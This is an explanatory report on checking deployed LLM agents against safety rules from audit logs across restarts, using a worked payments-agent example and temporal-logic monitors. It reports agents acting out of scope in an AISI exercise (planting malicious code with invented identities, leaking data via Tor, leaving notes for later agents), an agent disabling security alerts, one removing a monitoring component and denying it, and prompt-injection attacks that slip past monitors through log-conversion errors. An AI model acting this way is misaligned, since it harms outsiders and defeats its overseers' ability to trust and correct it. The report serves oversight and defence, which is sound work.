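# Checking deployed AI agents for safety violations from their logs, across restarts

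## Agents, logs, restarts and the idea of checking a trace

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, which are functions that let it read a mailbox, query a database or move money. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model that selects which of the available functions to call, with what arguments and in what order. The model only produces text. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the model a prompt, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. The harness repeats these steps until the task ends or somebody stops it.

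The agent's trace is the ordered sequence of messages, tool calls and results that this loop produces. The audit log is the stored record of the trace, usually written by the harness. The log can be incomplete, for example if the harness fails to record a tool call. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that the log in the company's Managed Agents service is append-only (new entries are added at the end and old ones are never changed) and holds every model call, tool call and result, so an engineer can reconstruct a whole run from it. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it fairly describes what an operator would want.

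Agents that work for weeks rarely run as one unbroken process. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long task exceeds that limit, so the harness has to summarise the history, drop parts of it or start afresh. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit, so the engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets unnecessary. Crashes also interrupt agents. In Anthropic's earlier design, the harness, the log and the working files shared one container (an isolated environment on a server), so the log was lost when the container failed. The later design keeps the log outside the container, and a new harness fetches it and resumes from the last event. Operators also restart agents for routine reasons, such as a new model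 version or a server update.

A session is the period from when the agent starts to when it next stops. (Anthropic also uses "session" for the log itself.) An agent that has run for a month may have had thirty sessions or three hundred, and the operator is asking about all of them together.

### A payments agent

Suppose that a small company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent collects invoices from a mailbox, asks the bookkeeper for approval and sends transfers through the bank's programming interface. Every night at midnight the operator stops it and starts it again with an empty context. It works under three rules:

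- R1: each transfer needs an approval that names the same payee and the same amount, given at most 24 hours before.
- R2: transfers in any 24 hours total at most 5,000 euros.
- R3: the agent never pays an invoice twice.

The company and its agent are invented, but rules like these are realistic. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives these examples from finance: a ban on large transactions without human authorisation and a ban on exceeding an account's daily limit.

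Checking these rules requires comparing records across transfers and sessions. If the bookkeeper approves a payment on Monday at 16:00 and the agent makes it on Tuesday at 09:00, seventeen hours have passed and R1 holds, but Tuesday's records alone would show a transfer without an approval. Transfers of 3,000 euros on Monday at 22:00 and 2,500 euros on Tuesday at 08:00 add up to 5,500 euros in ten hours, which violates R2, but neither day's total would show the violation. Checking R3 can require records from any earlier date, since a payment in March makes the same payment in June a violation.

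Kekatos and colleagues note that the harm in attacks on agents seldom shows in any single call. They cite STAC, a collection of recorded attacks built from individually harmless steps. Its creators reported attack success rates above 90%.

### Checking the run that happened

The strongest assurance that a program obeys a rule is a proof that covers every possible execution. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gives an example in which one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and another takes messages out. The first process must never write to a full buffer, and the second must never read from an empty one. If n is the number of messages in the buffer, this means that 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Lamport attached a condition to each point in the two programs, showed that the conditions hold at the start, and then showed that no single step of either process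 can make them false. The formula 0 ≤ n ≤ b is therefore an invariant, which means that it holds at every moment of every execution, however the two processes interleave.

The argument requires a complete account of the steps the program can take, and nobody has a useful one for a language model. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, lists the obstacles: language models are stochastic, their internal reasoning is opaque, and developers keep updating them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise describes static verification of a whole system as currently impractical if the system contains a language model. The harness, however, is ordinary code, and an engineer could in principle prove that a small payment gate inside it refuses any transfer that would break R2, but proving what the model will request remains out of reach.

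Testing is less demanding. A tester chooses inputs, runs the system on them and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This leaves the agent's behaviour untested on inputs that nobody thought of, which are most of the inputs for an agent that reads other people's email.

Runtime verification checks only the execution that took place. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. In the paper's notation, φ is the set of executions that a rule allows, w is the observed execution, and the check is whether w belongs to φ. A proof has to show that every execution the system could produce belongs to φ, which is generally much harder and requires a model of the system. Runtime verification needs only w, so the system can remain a black box, which makes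 the approach attractive for language models. The result applies only to w, so *SoK* treats runtime verification as a complement to static proof, not a replacement.

The check covers the steps the agent took, because a good outcome does not show that those steps were acceptable. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that treats tool calls as typed events, gives an example of two runs that would both pass a check of the final answer. The framework instead checks whether a search came before the answer, whether the agent read a required file, and whether every entity in the answer appears in some tool result. The payments agent could likewise pay the right supplier the right amount without ever asking for approval.

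A monitor is the program that does the checking. It can work online, reading events as they occur, or offline, reading the log afterwards. Alamdari and colleagues observe that an online monitor can also be used offline, by running it on the first record, then on the first two, and so on, and collecting the verdicts. The list of verdicts also shows at which record the verdict changed. Unlike online checking, offline checking can apply a rule written after the run. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval", and checked them by replaying thousands of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, without starting an agent or calling a model.

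An offline check finds a bad transfer only after the money has left. An online monitor can intervene, but it doesn't have to. Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification to detection, which typically leaves the run unchanged, and treat intervention as something for engineers to build on top of it. A blocking system sits between the model's request and the tool. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents one called Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into logical formulas and constrains the model's output as it is generated. Its developers report full conformance on the benchmarks they used. Alamdari and colleagues try gentler interventions, such as sampling a different output or reminding the model of the rule it is about to break.

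A detector and a blocker can run the same rule and still need different error rates. The five rules of Kekatos and colleagues fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks in their main AgentDojo sample, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The recorded runs contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every risky action they recognised. A person who reviews flagged runs the next morning would have a lot to read, though it might be worth the time. If the rules had blocked actions instead, they could have held up nearly a third of the legitimate jobs, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules for triage only. An agent whose transfer is blocked may also split the sum in two or look for another route, and replaying old logs can't show whether it would.

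An operator who checks a month of stored logs is doing offline detection. The transfers have already gone out, so the operator can only determine whether any of them broke a rule.

### What a finite log can settle

What such a check can establish depends on the form of the rule. Lamport's 1977 paper introduced the distinction between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. The buffer rule is a safety property. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually terminates if its input is correct.

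In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this precise. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every σ outside P has a finite beginning whose every continuation is also outside P. The "bad thing" therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later undoes it. One of their examples is first-come-first-served, where the bad thing is serving a request before an older one. For R3, it is paying an invoice a second time. A refund from the supplier the next day would correct the accounts, but the agent would still have paid twice.

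P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a trace can be continued so that the whole trace satisfies P. An example from Alamdari and colleagues that applies to the payments agent is that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. Payment complies with this rule however late it comes, so no log of any length can prove a breach. If the rule sets a deadline of thirty days from receipt, it becomes a safety property, and a log can show a breach on day 31. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "Pay every invoice exactly once" combines R3 with a requirement that every invoice eventually be paid, and a log can prove a breach only of R3. Operators who want to check their rules from logs should therefore include deadlines in those rules.

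R1, R2 and R3 are all safety properties. None of them looks like Lamport's invariant, which concerns the state at a single moment, but Lamport notes in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that extra variables turn any safety property into an invariant. For R2, the extra variable is the sum of the transfers in the past 24 hours, and the invariant is that this sum never exceeds 5,000 euros. For R3, it is a counter for each invoice, which must never exceed one. These variables have to be stored somewhere that survives a restart, because a counter held only in the harness's memory is lost at midnight.

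Suppose the log for September holds 400 transfers. If two of them pay the same invoice and the records are accurate, the agent has broken R3, and nothing it does in October can change that. If no two pay the same invoice, the log still does not prove that the agent obeys R3, because the 401st transfer could be a repeat. Leucker and Schallhart consider it misleading to report a "never" rule as true merely because the forbidden event has not occurred yet, and they add an inconclusive verdict for this situation. A long run of similar nights does not help much either. When a finite-state system returns to exactly the same state, a verifier with a full model of it may conclude that the loop can repeat forever. But a log shows only some of the variables, as Leucker and Schallhart point out, so two states that look the same in it may differ in the variables it omits.

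A few safety rules can be permanently satisfied. For example, "No transfers before the owner has signed the bank mandate" can no longer be broken once the owner has signed, provided no transfer came first. More important for the operator, a complete and accurate log is enough to establish whether the agent broke a rule in the past. The operator can use it to determine whether the agent paid any invoice twice in September, because September's events are finite and over. The same applies to whether the agent has ever broken a rule, so the limit on predicting the future does not matter here. The difficulty is ensuring that the log is complete and accurate.

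### From the action to the claim

For example, on Tuesday at 09:00 the model outputs a request to send 1,800 euros to a supplier for invoice 311. The harness passes the request to the bank, which sends the money. The harness then records the time, tool, payee, amount and invoice number. Some days later, the monitor reads the record, searches earlier records for a matching approval and returns a verdict on R1. Finally, someone reports to the company's auditor that the agent made no unapproved transfers in September.

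Information can go missing at every step. If the harness crashes after the bank confirms a payment but before recording it, the payment is missing from the log. The same happens if the agent runs a script that contacts the bank without going through the harness. If the record lacks the payee, the monitor cannot match the transfer to an approval and should report R1 as undecidable for that transfer. Where a rule depends on what a text means, such as whether "fine by me, go ahead" approved this amount, a person or a model must label the event before any logic can apply to it. Alamdari and colleagues' proof that their monitor is sound assumes perfect labels.

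Overstating the result is probably easiest when putting the monitor's verdict into words, a step that involves no software. For R1, the monitor returned "no violation so far" on the records from 1 to 30 September. This is easily mistaken for the broader claim "The agent does not make unapproved payments", which also covers October and every transfer that never reached the log.

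## What counts as a violation

The three rules for the payments agent specify amounts, payees and time limits, so a monitor can check them with almost no changes. Operators usually start with a looser rule, such as an instruction to stay within the scope of the task. Someone has to decide which events violate that rule before anyone can count violations, and different decisions can produce very different counts for the same behaviour.

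HarnessAudit-Bench (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work involved. It has 210 test tasks from fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering, for single agents and for teams of agents with different roles. Each task comes with a list of the tools each role may and may not use. The lists have 11,586 entries in total, an average of about 55 per task: 8.5 useful tools, 27.9 forbidden ones and 18.7 that are unnecessary but allowed. Another 3,094 rules restrict what an action may do and which files, records and other objects it may touch.

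With such a list, checking scope only requires looking things up. The list still reflects judgements, because Liu and colleagues count using a tool irrelevant to the task as a violation. If the payments agent opened the company calendar for no reason, another operator might consider that wasteful but not a violation.

### Who set the rule, and where

R1 comes from the company. The bank has its own terms for using its API, and the agent could break those, say by sending too many requests a minute, while following R1, R2 and R3. The operator's count will include such a breach only if the operator decided to check the bank's terms too.

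An agent can violate a limit that nobody wrote down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. Some of them used it to act against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into accepting it.

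AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people, because it had not seemed clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A monitor that checked only explicit prohibitions would have had no rule against either. AISI still classed the actions as outside the scope of the test, which seems right. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of them broke its terms of service.

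The definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers breaches of "explicit or implicit policies" that an operator imposes on an agent. This suits an investigator who reads a log after something has gone wrong. But a program can't check an implicit policy until somebody writes it down. If they write it after reading the log, the violation count no longer measures how well the agent followed a rule it had been given. A rule written late may still be fair, but the operator should record when it was added.

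Instructions can also conflict. The Vanguard USA, relaying a report in The Verge, describes an OpenAI agent that turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent justified this with an earlier instruction not to send the team any Slack messages. The instruction literally covers alerts, though whoever gave it probably did not mean that. The payments agent could have the same problem if the bookkeeper wrote "don't bother me with anything under 100 euros". Either this message amends R1 or the agent's next small transfer violates it, and the monitor can determine which only if the operator has specified who may change R1.

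### From a request to a harm

An agent's action passes through several stages. The model issues a tool call, a control may block it, the tool may carry it out, and the result may hurt someone. A reviewer can count a violation at any of these stages.

Suppose the operator has added a gate to the harness to block any transfer without a matching approval. On Wednesday at 10:02 the agent requests a transfer of 2,400 euros for invoice 318. Nobody has approved it, so the gate blocks it. At 10:03 the agent repeats the request and the gate blocks it again. The agent writes to the bookkeeper, naming the payee and the amount, and at 11:30 the bookkeeper replies "fine, go ahead". At 11:31 the agent requests the transfer a third time, the gate accepts the reply as an approval, and the bank pays.

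The number of R1 violations on Wednesday depends on the definition:

| What the operator counts | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Completed transfers without an approval | 0 |
| Requests without an approval | 2 |
| Invoices with at least one unapproved request | 1 |
| Sessions with at least one unapproved request | 1 |
| Completed transfers, if the approval itself must state payee and amount | 1 |
| Requests, if the approval itself must state payee and amount | 3 |
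| Transfers that cost the company money it did not owe | 0 |

There is a case for each of these definitions. The wording of R1 ("each transfer needs an approval") favours counting completed transfers. An operator worried that the gate might fail has reason to count requests, since without the gate the money would have left at 10:02. But if the gate's refusal message includes an instruction to ask the bookkeeper, sending a request may be the normal way to find out that an approval is missing. In that case, the request at 10:02 is easier to excuse than the repeat at 10:03.

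Published figures also measure violations at different stages. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) present a program that turns a written policy into a gate on tool calls. They tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where text planted in the agent's data tries to make it send money to an attacker. With the gate, the attack success rate was 0% over 288 pairs of task and attack. But in four of those tasks alone, the agent tried 37 times to pay the attacker's account, and the gate blocked every attempt. The 37 attempts are better evidence of how the agent would behave without the gate, because the 0% is a result for the agent and gate together.

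*R2A-Sales* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) counts blocked attempts as violations, whereas an attack success rate does not. The benchmark puts language models in the role of sales agents who must follow rules on consent, pricing and truthful claims. If an agent tries to register a customer who has not consented, the software records a violation even if an authorisation check stops the call from taking effect.

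A count of successful attacks can also leave out actions that the agent completed. When Yu and colleagues repeated their tests with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, in 1.6% of the pairs in the office-work tasks the agent carried out deletions that the attacker had ordered. Those runs do not count as successes because the attacker's overall goal failed.

Whether an act counts as a completed violation or only an attempt depends on the rule. The agent in AISI's exercise opened a pull request, which is a public proposal to change a project's code. This would be a completed violation of a rule against contacting outsiders, but only an attempt to violate a rule against putting malicious code into other people's software, because a human reviewer stopped it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, so an operator who counted only harms would report zero.

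### Actions, sessions and incidents

The number of violations also depends on the unit counted. AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. Its investigators catalogued 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, and AISI declared one security incident. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counted by run, the overall violation rate is 10 in 122, or 8%, but it varies widely by model. Mythos 5 had violations in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The remaining 44 runs had none.

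According to AISI, the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 separate decisions to leave the scope of the test. The number of actions helps show how much an agent did, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent starts to misbehave. The number of runs is a better guide to that, though still imperfect here because the runs are not fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

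Tallies across companies have the same problem. The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. His own tally is over 80. Without a shared unit, it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from events the companies left out and how much from splitting the same events more finely.

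The session is a convenient unit for the payments agent because the harness marks where each one begins and ends, but the operator chooses its length. If the operator restarts the agent once a day and it makes one unapproved transfer in a 30-day month, one session in 30 contains a violation. If the operator restarts it twice a day, the same behavior gives one in 60. Counting incidents avoids this problem, but somebody must then decide which events belong together. Twelve unapproved transfers that stem from one misread email are plausibly one incident, but the operator has to investigate to learn that they share a cause.

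### Repeats and severity

It can be unclear how many actions a single approval covers. Yu and colleagues ran an agent without a gate on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where the policy requires the customer's confirmation for certain changes. The agent made 353 calls that changed something, such as a booking, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke at least one of the policy clauses the researchers had encoded. Under a more permissive "batch" reading of the confirmation clause, the share falls to 36.8%, or about 130 calls, so whether about a hundred calls count as violations depends on how one reads that clause. Presumably the strict reading applies a confirmation only to the first call that follows it, while the batch reading lets one "yes" cover several changes.

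R1 has the same ambiguity. Suppose a supplier sends two 600-euro invoices on the same day, and the bookkeeper approves one 600-euro payment to that supplier. If the agent pays both invoices, it sends 1,200 euros when the bookkeeper approved only 600. R1 as written still holds, because each transfer has a matching approval less than 24 hours old. R3 also holds, because the agent paid no invoice twice. To catch the unapproved payment, R1 has to specify that each approval covers only one transfer.

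Repeated violations can be combined across sessions either by pooling them or by averaging the session rates. Suppose an agent makes 90 transfers in one session, nine of them unapproved, and ten in another, five of them unapproved. The pooled rate is 14 in 100, or 14%, but the average of the two session rates, 10% and 50%, is 30%. The results differ because pooling gives busy sessions more influence, while averaging gives every session the same influence. Within one benchmark, Liu and colleagues pool the violations for tools and resources but average task by task for information leaks.

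They also sort violations into low and high severity and give each level a weight. The weights keep a trivial violation from counting as much as a serious one, but the total can hide a serious one. With weights of 1 and 5, for example, a score of 5 could mean five late approvals or one payment to a fraudster. An operator with few violations can avoid this problem by listing them. Qin and Zhao fix the severity of each rule in advance, so the judge that reads a conversation doesn't decide whether a breach is serious. An operator who grades severity only after reading the log will be tempted to call the awkward cases minor.

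### Structural rules and content rules

A program can check a structural rule from recorded fields, such as the tool, recipient, amount and time. R2 is structural, and so is most of R1. A content rule requires a person or a model to judge what a text means, as R1 does for a reply such as "fine, go ahead".

Many rules combine the two in different proportions. The detectors in *R2A-Sales* fall into four classes:

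- Software alone detects some violations from the state of the system, such as the registration of a customer who has not consented.
- For others, a model extracts a claim from the agent's message and software compares it with a protected record of events. If the agent tells a customer that it has sent a brochure and the record shows no successful delivery, the claim is false.
- Some acts count as violations only in a certain situation. Continuing to sell is normal until the customer has explicitly declined.
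- In the largest class, a model identifies an act in the conversation, and a fixed table translates the act into a violation.

Qin and Zhao state that the judging model's mistakes carry over into their count of serious violations, but not into their records of tool calls and consent, which do not depend on the model.

Qin and Zhao's headline figure shows a different problem of definition, because a conversation can fail their test without breaking a rule. The models answered 89.9% to 99.1% of isolated questions about the rules correctly, but only 3.0% to 17.3% of their sales conversations counted as compliant. To be compliant, a conversation must also reach a safe end state, so an agent that uses up its six turns without breaking any rule fails. Qin and Zhao call this a "safe stall". The other conversations, over 80%, therefore did not necessarily all contain violations.

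Structural rules can also be wrong, because translating a written policy into rules can introduce errors. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from written policies. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. A monitor with this rule would flag every correctly handled customer. Another extracted rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. The researchers repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of those for a retail shop after automatic checks against the tools' specifications.

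Some bad rules pass such checks, so Yu and colleagues also replay each rule over old runs in which the agent completed its task. One rule from their development work would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in those runs. An operator can do the same with last month's log. A very high hit rate is a good reason to read some of the flagged cases before reporting a number, but it doesn't prove the rule is wrong, because an agent can complete its task and still break the policy every time.

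Sometimes the easiest solution is to change the procedure the agent works under. If the bookkeeper approves payments with a button that stores the payee, the amount and the time, the monitor no longer has to interpret emails. R1 could then require that, for each completed transfer, the log contains a button approval by the bookkeeper, at most 24 hours old, with the same payee and amount, that no earlier transfer has used. Each transfer without such an approval counts as one violation, and refused requests are counted separately. If the bookkeeper had pressed the button on Wednesday at 11:30, this version would give no violations and two refused requests.

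### The violation and its evidence

An unapproved transfer violates R1 when the bank carries it out, whether or not the harness records it. Missing records therefore make the number of violations counted from the logs too low, and a transfer that the harness records twice can make it too high.

In AISI's exercise, the out-of-scope actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute noticed on 28 July because its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs and found the other cases. If the agent had not used Tor, its earlier actions would still have been out of scope, but AISI might have found them later or not at all.

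Violations can go undetected for months. TechRadar cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the company did not detect for 72 days. A count of July's violations made in August would have missed it. Operators should therefore record each violation under the date it happened and expect the totals for past months to rise.

An agent's statements about its own conduct are weak evidence. The Vanguard USA relays a second OpenAI case, in which GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring component from a user's code and denied it when asked. For the same reason, Yu and colleagues' gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages. A monitor for R1 should look for the bookkeeper's reply and ignore the agent's claim to have one.

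*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, distinguishes a violation from the place where it becomes observable, which it calls the violation's "exposure". This is unrelated to exposure as the denominator of a violation rate. The violation and its exposure can be far apart. Suppose the payments agent reads an email on Monday claiming that a supplier is pre-approved, and saves the claim as a note. On Thursday it relies on the note and pays the supplier without asking. Under R1 the violation is Thursday's transfer. Chen and colleagues would also look for the step at which the note came to be treated as an approval, since permission to save a note doesn't include permission to act on it. If the agent pays five invoices because of the note, there are five violations under R1, all with the same origin.

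### Two official definitions

NIST (the US standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the cybersecurity agency) define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. An incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation, and the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as one example. A "near-miss" is an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. The agencies' recommended practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though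 they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, summarise these as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably falls outside the EU definition because it had none of these results. Guidance from the European Commission includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

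An unapproved transfer of 2,400 euros by the payments agent violates R1. It could also be an SI control incident if 2,400 euros is "significant", but the agencies leave that open and list severity scores as future work. It is very unlikely to be a serious incident under the AI Act. In any case, the Act's reporting duty falls on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, not on a small company that uses one. Wednesday's two refused requests might be near-misses, although the risk was hardly imminent with a reliable gate in place.

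The cause also matters to the US agencies. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to pay immediately, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the transfer counts under R1 like any other. The agencies treat the action as instructed, because an adversary directed it, so they don't consider it the primary cause of an SI control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The critic in TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for a laboratory studying what its models do unprompted, but the cause makes little difference to a company that has lost money. The exclusion also means that nobody can classify the transfer until they know what the agent had read.

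These categories may change. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents and for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed the need for consistent terms to classify incidents. Until the terms are standardized, an operator who reports "no incidents" should say which definition they used.

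### Narrow rules or broad ones

People who write rules for agents disagree about how much to leave to judgement. The argument for narrow, machine-checkable rules is that everyone who applies the same rule to the same log gets the same count. A few such rules can also cover a range of attacks. Three structural rules covered all nine goals of the banking attacks that Yu and colleagues studied, and for seven of those goals it was enough to check whether the user had named the target of the action. A monitor that can check where an account number came from does not need to recognise malicious text.

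In the same experiments, such rules missed some attacks. The banking policy permits payments to anyone the user has named or who appears in the account's history. In 8 of the 288 pairs, the agent followed an attacker's order to pay someone already in that history, so the user lost control of the money although the agent broke no rule. The policy also blocks some harmless payments. For example, the gate refused when a user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

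A broad rule, such as "do nothing the operator would object to", would catch the diverted payments. AISI's investigators were free to use their judgement, so they could count an agent's invented identities as out of scope even though probably no one would have written a rule against them in advance. But judges can disagree about ordinary cases. In one conversation from *R2A-Sales*, a customer ended the discussion and asked the agent to stop selling. The agent, GPT-5 mini, again offered to verify the list of fees, and the benchmark recorded this as selling after a refusal. A reasonable reader could call it an answer to the customer's earlier concern. Qin and Zhao require the judging model to quote the exact words behind each violation so that a second reader can check it, though the two may still disagree about whether those words are a violation. They acknowledge that their automatic quality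 checks do not establish that the model judges correctly.

Narrow rules seem the better basis for a count that others will rely on, with a broad review of some or all sessions reported separately. The review can also lead to new rules. If a reviewer finds that the payments agent sent a fraudulent payment to a known supplier, the operator can require every transfer to match an invoice from the same payee and apply the new rule to the old logs. September's count may then go up, so the operator needs to record which version of the rules was used for each result.

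## How a monitor checks a log

To check R1, a monitor converts each record into an event of a known type, keeps a short list of recent approvals, and compares every transfer with that list. The comparison is simple enough to do by hand. In published tests, problems come mostly from the conversion, or from a rule that does not match what its author intended.

### From records to events

The same action can appear in a log in several forms. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can read a file with a shell command, with a dedicated tool or through one field of a larger request, and that the arguments are written differently in each case. The paper's monitor, also called VIGIL, converts every call into an event with four parts: the action, its arguments by name, a status (success or error) and a shortened copy of the output. A successful call to the bank might become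 transfer(Alder, 1,800), where Alder is a supplier. A transfer that the gate refused would have the status "error", so a rule about completed transfers can ignore it.

Kekatos and colleagues replayed stored runs from AgentDojo and STAC, classifying tools by words in their names. One STAC attack calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete, in that order. The conversion drops the first two calls because they only read data. It counts confirm_for_deletion as an approval because the name contains "confirm", even though the agent itself made the call. The attack therefore passes a rule that requires approval before destructive actions.

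The monitor's list of approval words at first included "ack", meant for acknowledgements, which also matched the "ack" in "Slack" when an agent used AgentDojo's tools for adding and removing Slack users. Each of the 595 calls to these tools counted as an approval and silenced the rules for the rest of the run. Fixing this raised the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. An operator can look for such errors by listing the tools that produced approval events and reading a few examples of each.

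Losing detail in the conversion is harmless exactly when any two histories that look identical afterward have the same answer under the rule (Ferrando, 2026, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*). Otherwise, no monitor that reads only the converted events can always be right. Ferrando tested an agent that needs approval for an incident before it sends a report on that incident. With the incident numbers removed, approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as approval and a report for A, so the monitor let the report on B through. For R1, the conversion must keep the payee and the amount, but it can drop the text of the invoice.

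### R1 as a formula

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Alamdari and colleagues use, has "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", which describe what happens from a given moment onward. Approval rules are easier to write with operators that refer to the past. "Once A" holds if A is true now or was true earlier. "A since B" holds if B happened at some point and A has been true ever since. Kekatos and colleagues use "since" in a rule for a building's controls: an agent may set a zone above 28 only if maintenance mode has come on and not gone off since. A standing approval that the bookkeeper can withdraw would have the same form.

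R1 also has a time limit, and it refers to the same payee and amount in two different records. Metric first-order temporal logic can express both. "Metric" means that the operators can carry time limits, and "first-order" means that the rule can contain variables. With p for the payee and a for the amount, R1 becomes:

□ ∀p ∀a ( transfer(p, a) → ◆≤24h approval(p, a) )

The box □ means "always", ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "if … then", and ◆≤24h means "once in the past 24 hours". The formula means that at every moment, for every payee and amount, if a transfer takes place, then an approval for the same payee and amount occurred at most 24 hours before. Because the limit is written with ≤, an approval exactly 24 hours old satisfies R1. This detail is easy to get wrong. Kekatos and colleagues describe one of their own rules as requiring a consent "less than 24 h old", but the formula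 they ran also accepts one that is exactly 24 hours old.

A monitor usually searches for the opposite of the rule:

transfer(p, a) ∧ ¬◆≤24h approval(p, a)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". MonPoly, an established monitor for this logic that Kekatos and colleagues used, lists every pair of payee and amount that makes the formula true at a given record. The formula has to include the transfer because "no approval in the past 24 hours" alone is true of infinitely many pairs, which no program could list.

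In the stricter version of R1, each approval covers only one transfer, so both kinds of record need an approval number. A transfer then also breaks the rule if an earlier transfer has the same number.

### Six records by hand

Ferrando defines a monitor as a set of states with a starting state and two functions, δ and λ. δ takes the current state q and the next event σ and returns the new state, q′ = δ(q, σ). λ returns the verdict for that state. Only the state carries over from one event to the next, so it has to contain everything about the past that the rule can still depend on.

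The monitor often needs to store very little. For "once A" without a time limit, it stores a single bit, which becomes true when A first occurs and stays true. "A since B" also needs one bit, which is true if B holds now, or if A holds now and the bit was true at the previous event.

To check R1, the monitor needs a small table with the time of the latest approval for each pair of payee and amount. Earlier approvals for the same pair don't matter, because if any of them is recent enough, the latest one is too. The monitor can delete entries once they are more than 24 hours old.

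Suppose that the log contains these six records:

| | Time | Event | Approvals stored afterwards | Breaks R1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Monday 16:00 | approval(Alder, 1,800) | Alder 1,800: Monday 16:00 | no |
| 2 | Tuesday 09:00 | transfer(Alder, 1,800) | unchanged | no |
| 3 | Tuesday 10:00 | approval(Birch, 600) | Alder 1,800: Monday 16:00; Birch 600: Tuesday 10:00 | no |
| 4 | Wednesday 11:00 | transfer(Birch, 600) | none | yes |
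| 5 | Wednesday 11:30 | approval(Birch, 600) | Birch 600: Wednesday 11:30 | no |
| 6 | Wednesday 15:00 | transfer(Birch, 600) | unchanged | no |

At record 2, the monitor finds an approval for Alder that is 17 hours old, and R1 holds. At record 4, the approval for Birch is 25 hours old, so the monitor has already deleted it, and the transfer breaks R1. The bookkeeper approves another payment of 600 euros to Birch half an hour later. Record 4 still breaks R1, because the formula refers only to earlier records, but the new approval covers record 6, which pays a second invoice. Records 4 and 6 have the same action, payee and amount, and only the age of the approval differs.

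Kekatos and colleagues ran a test like this in MonPoly. Their log has a consent at hour 0, data exports at hours 12 and 48, a new consent at hour 50 and another export at hour 60. MonPoly flagged only the export at hour 48. They wrote the log themselves because none of the benchmarks they examined records real times.

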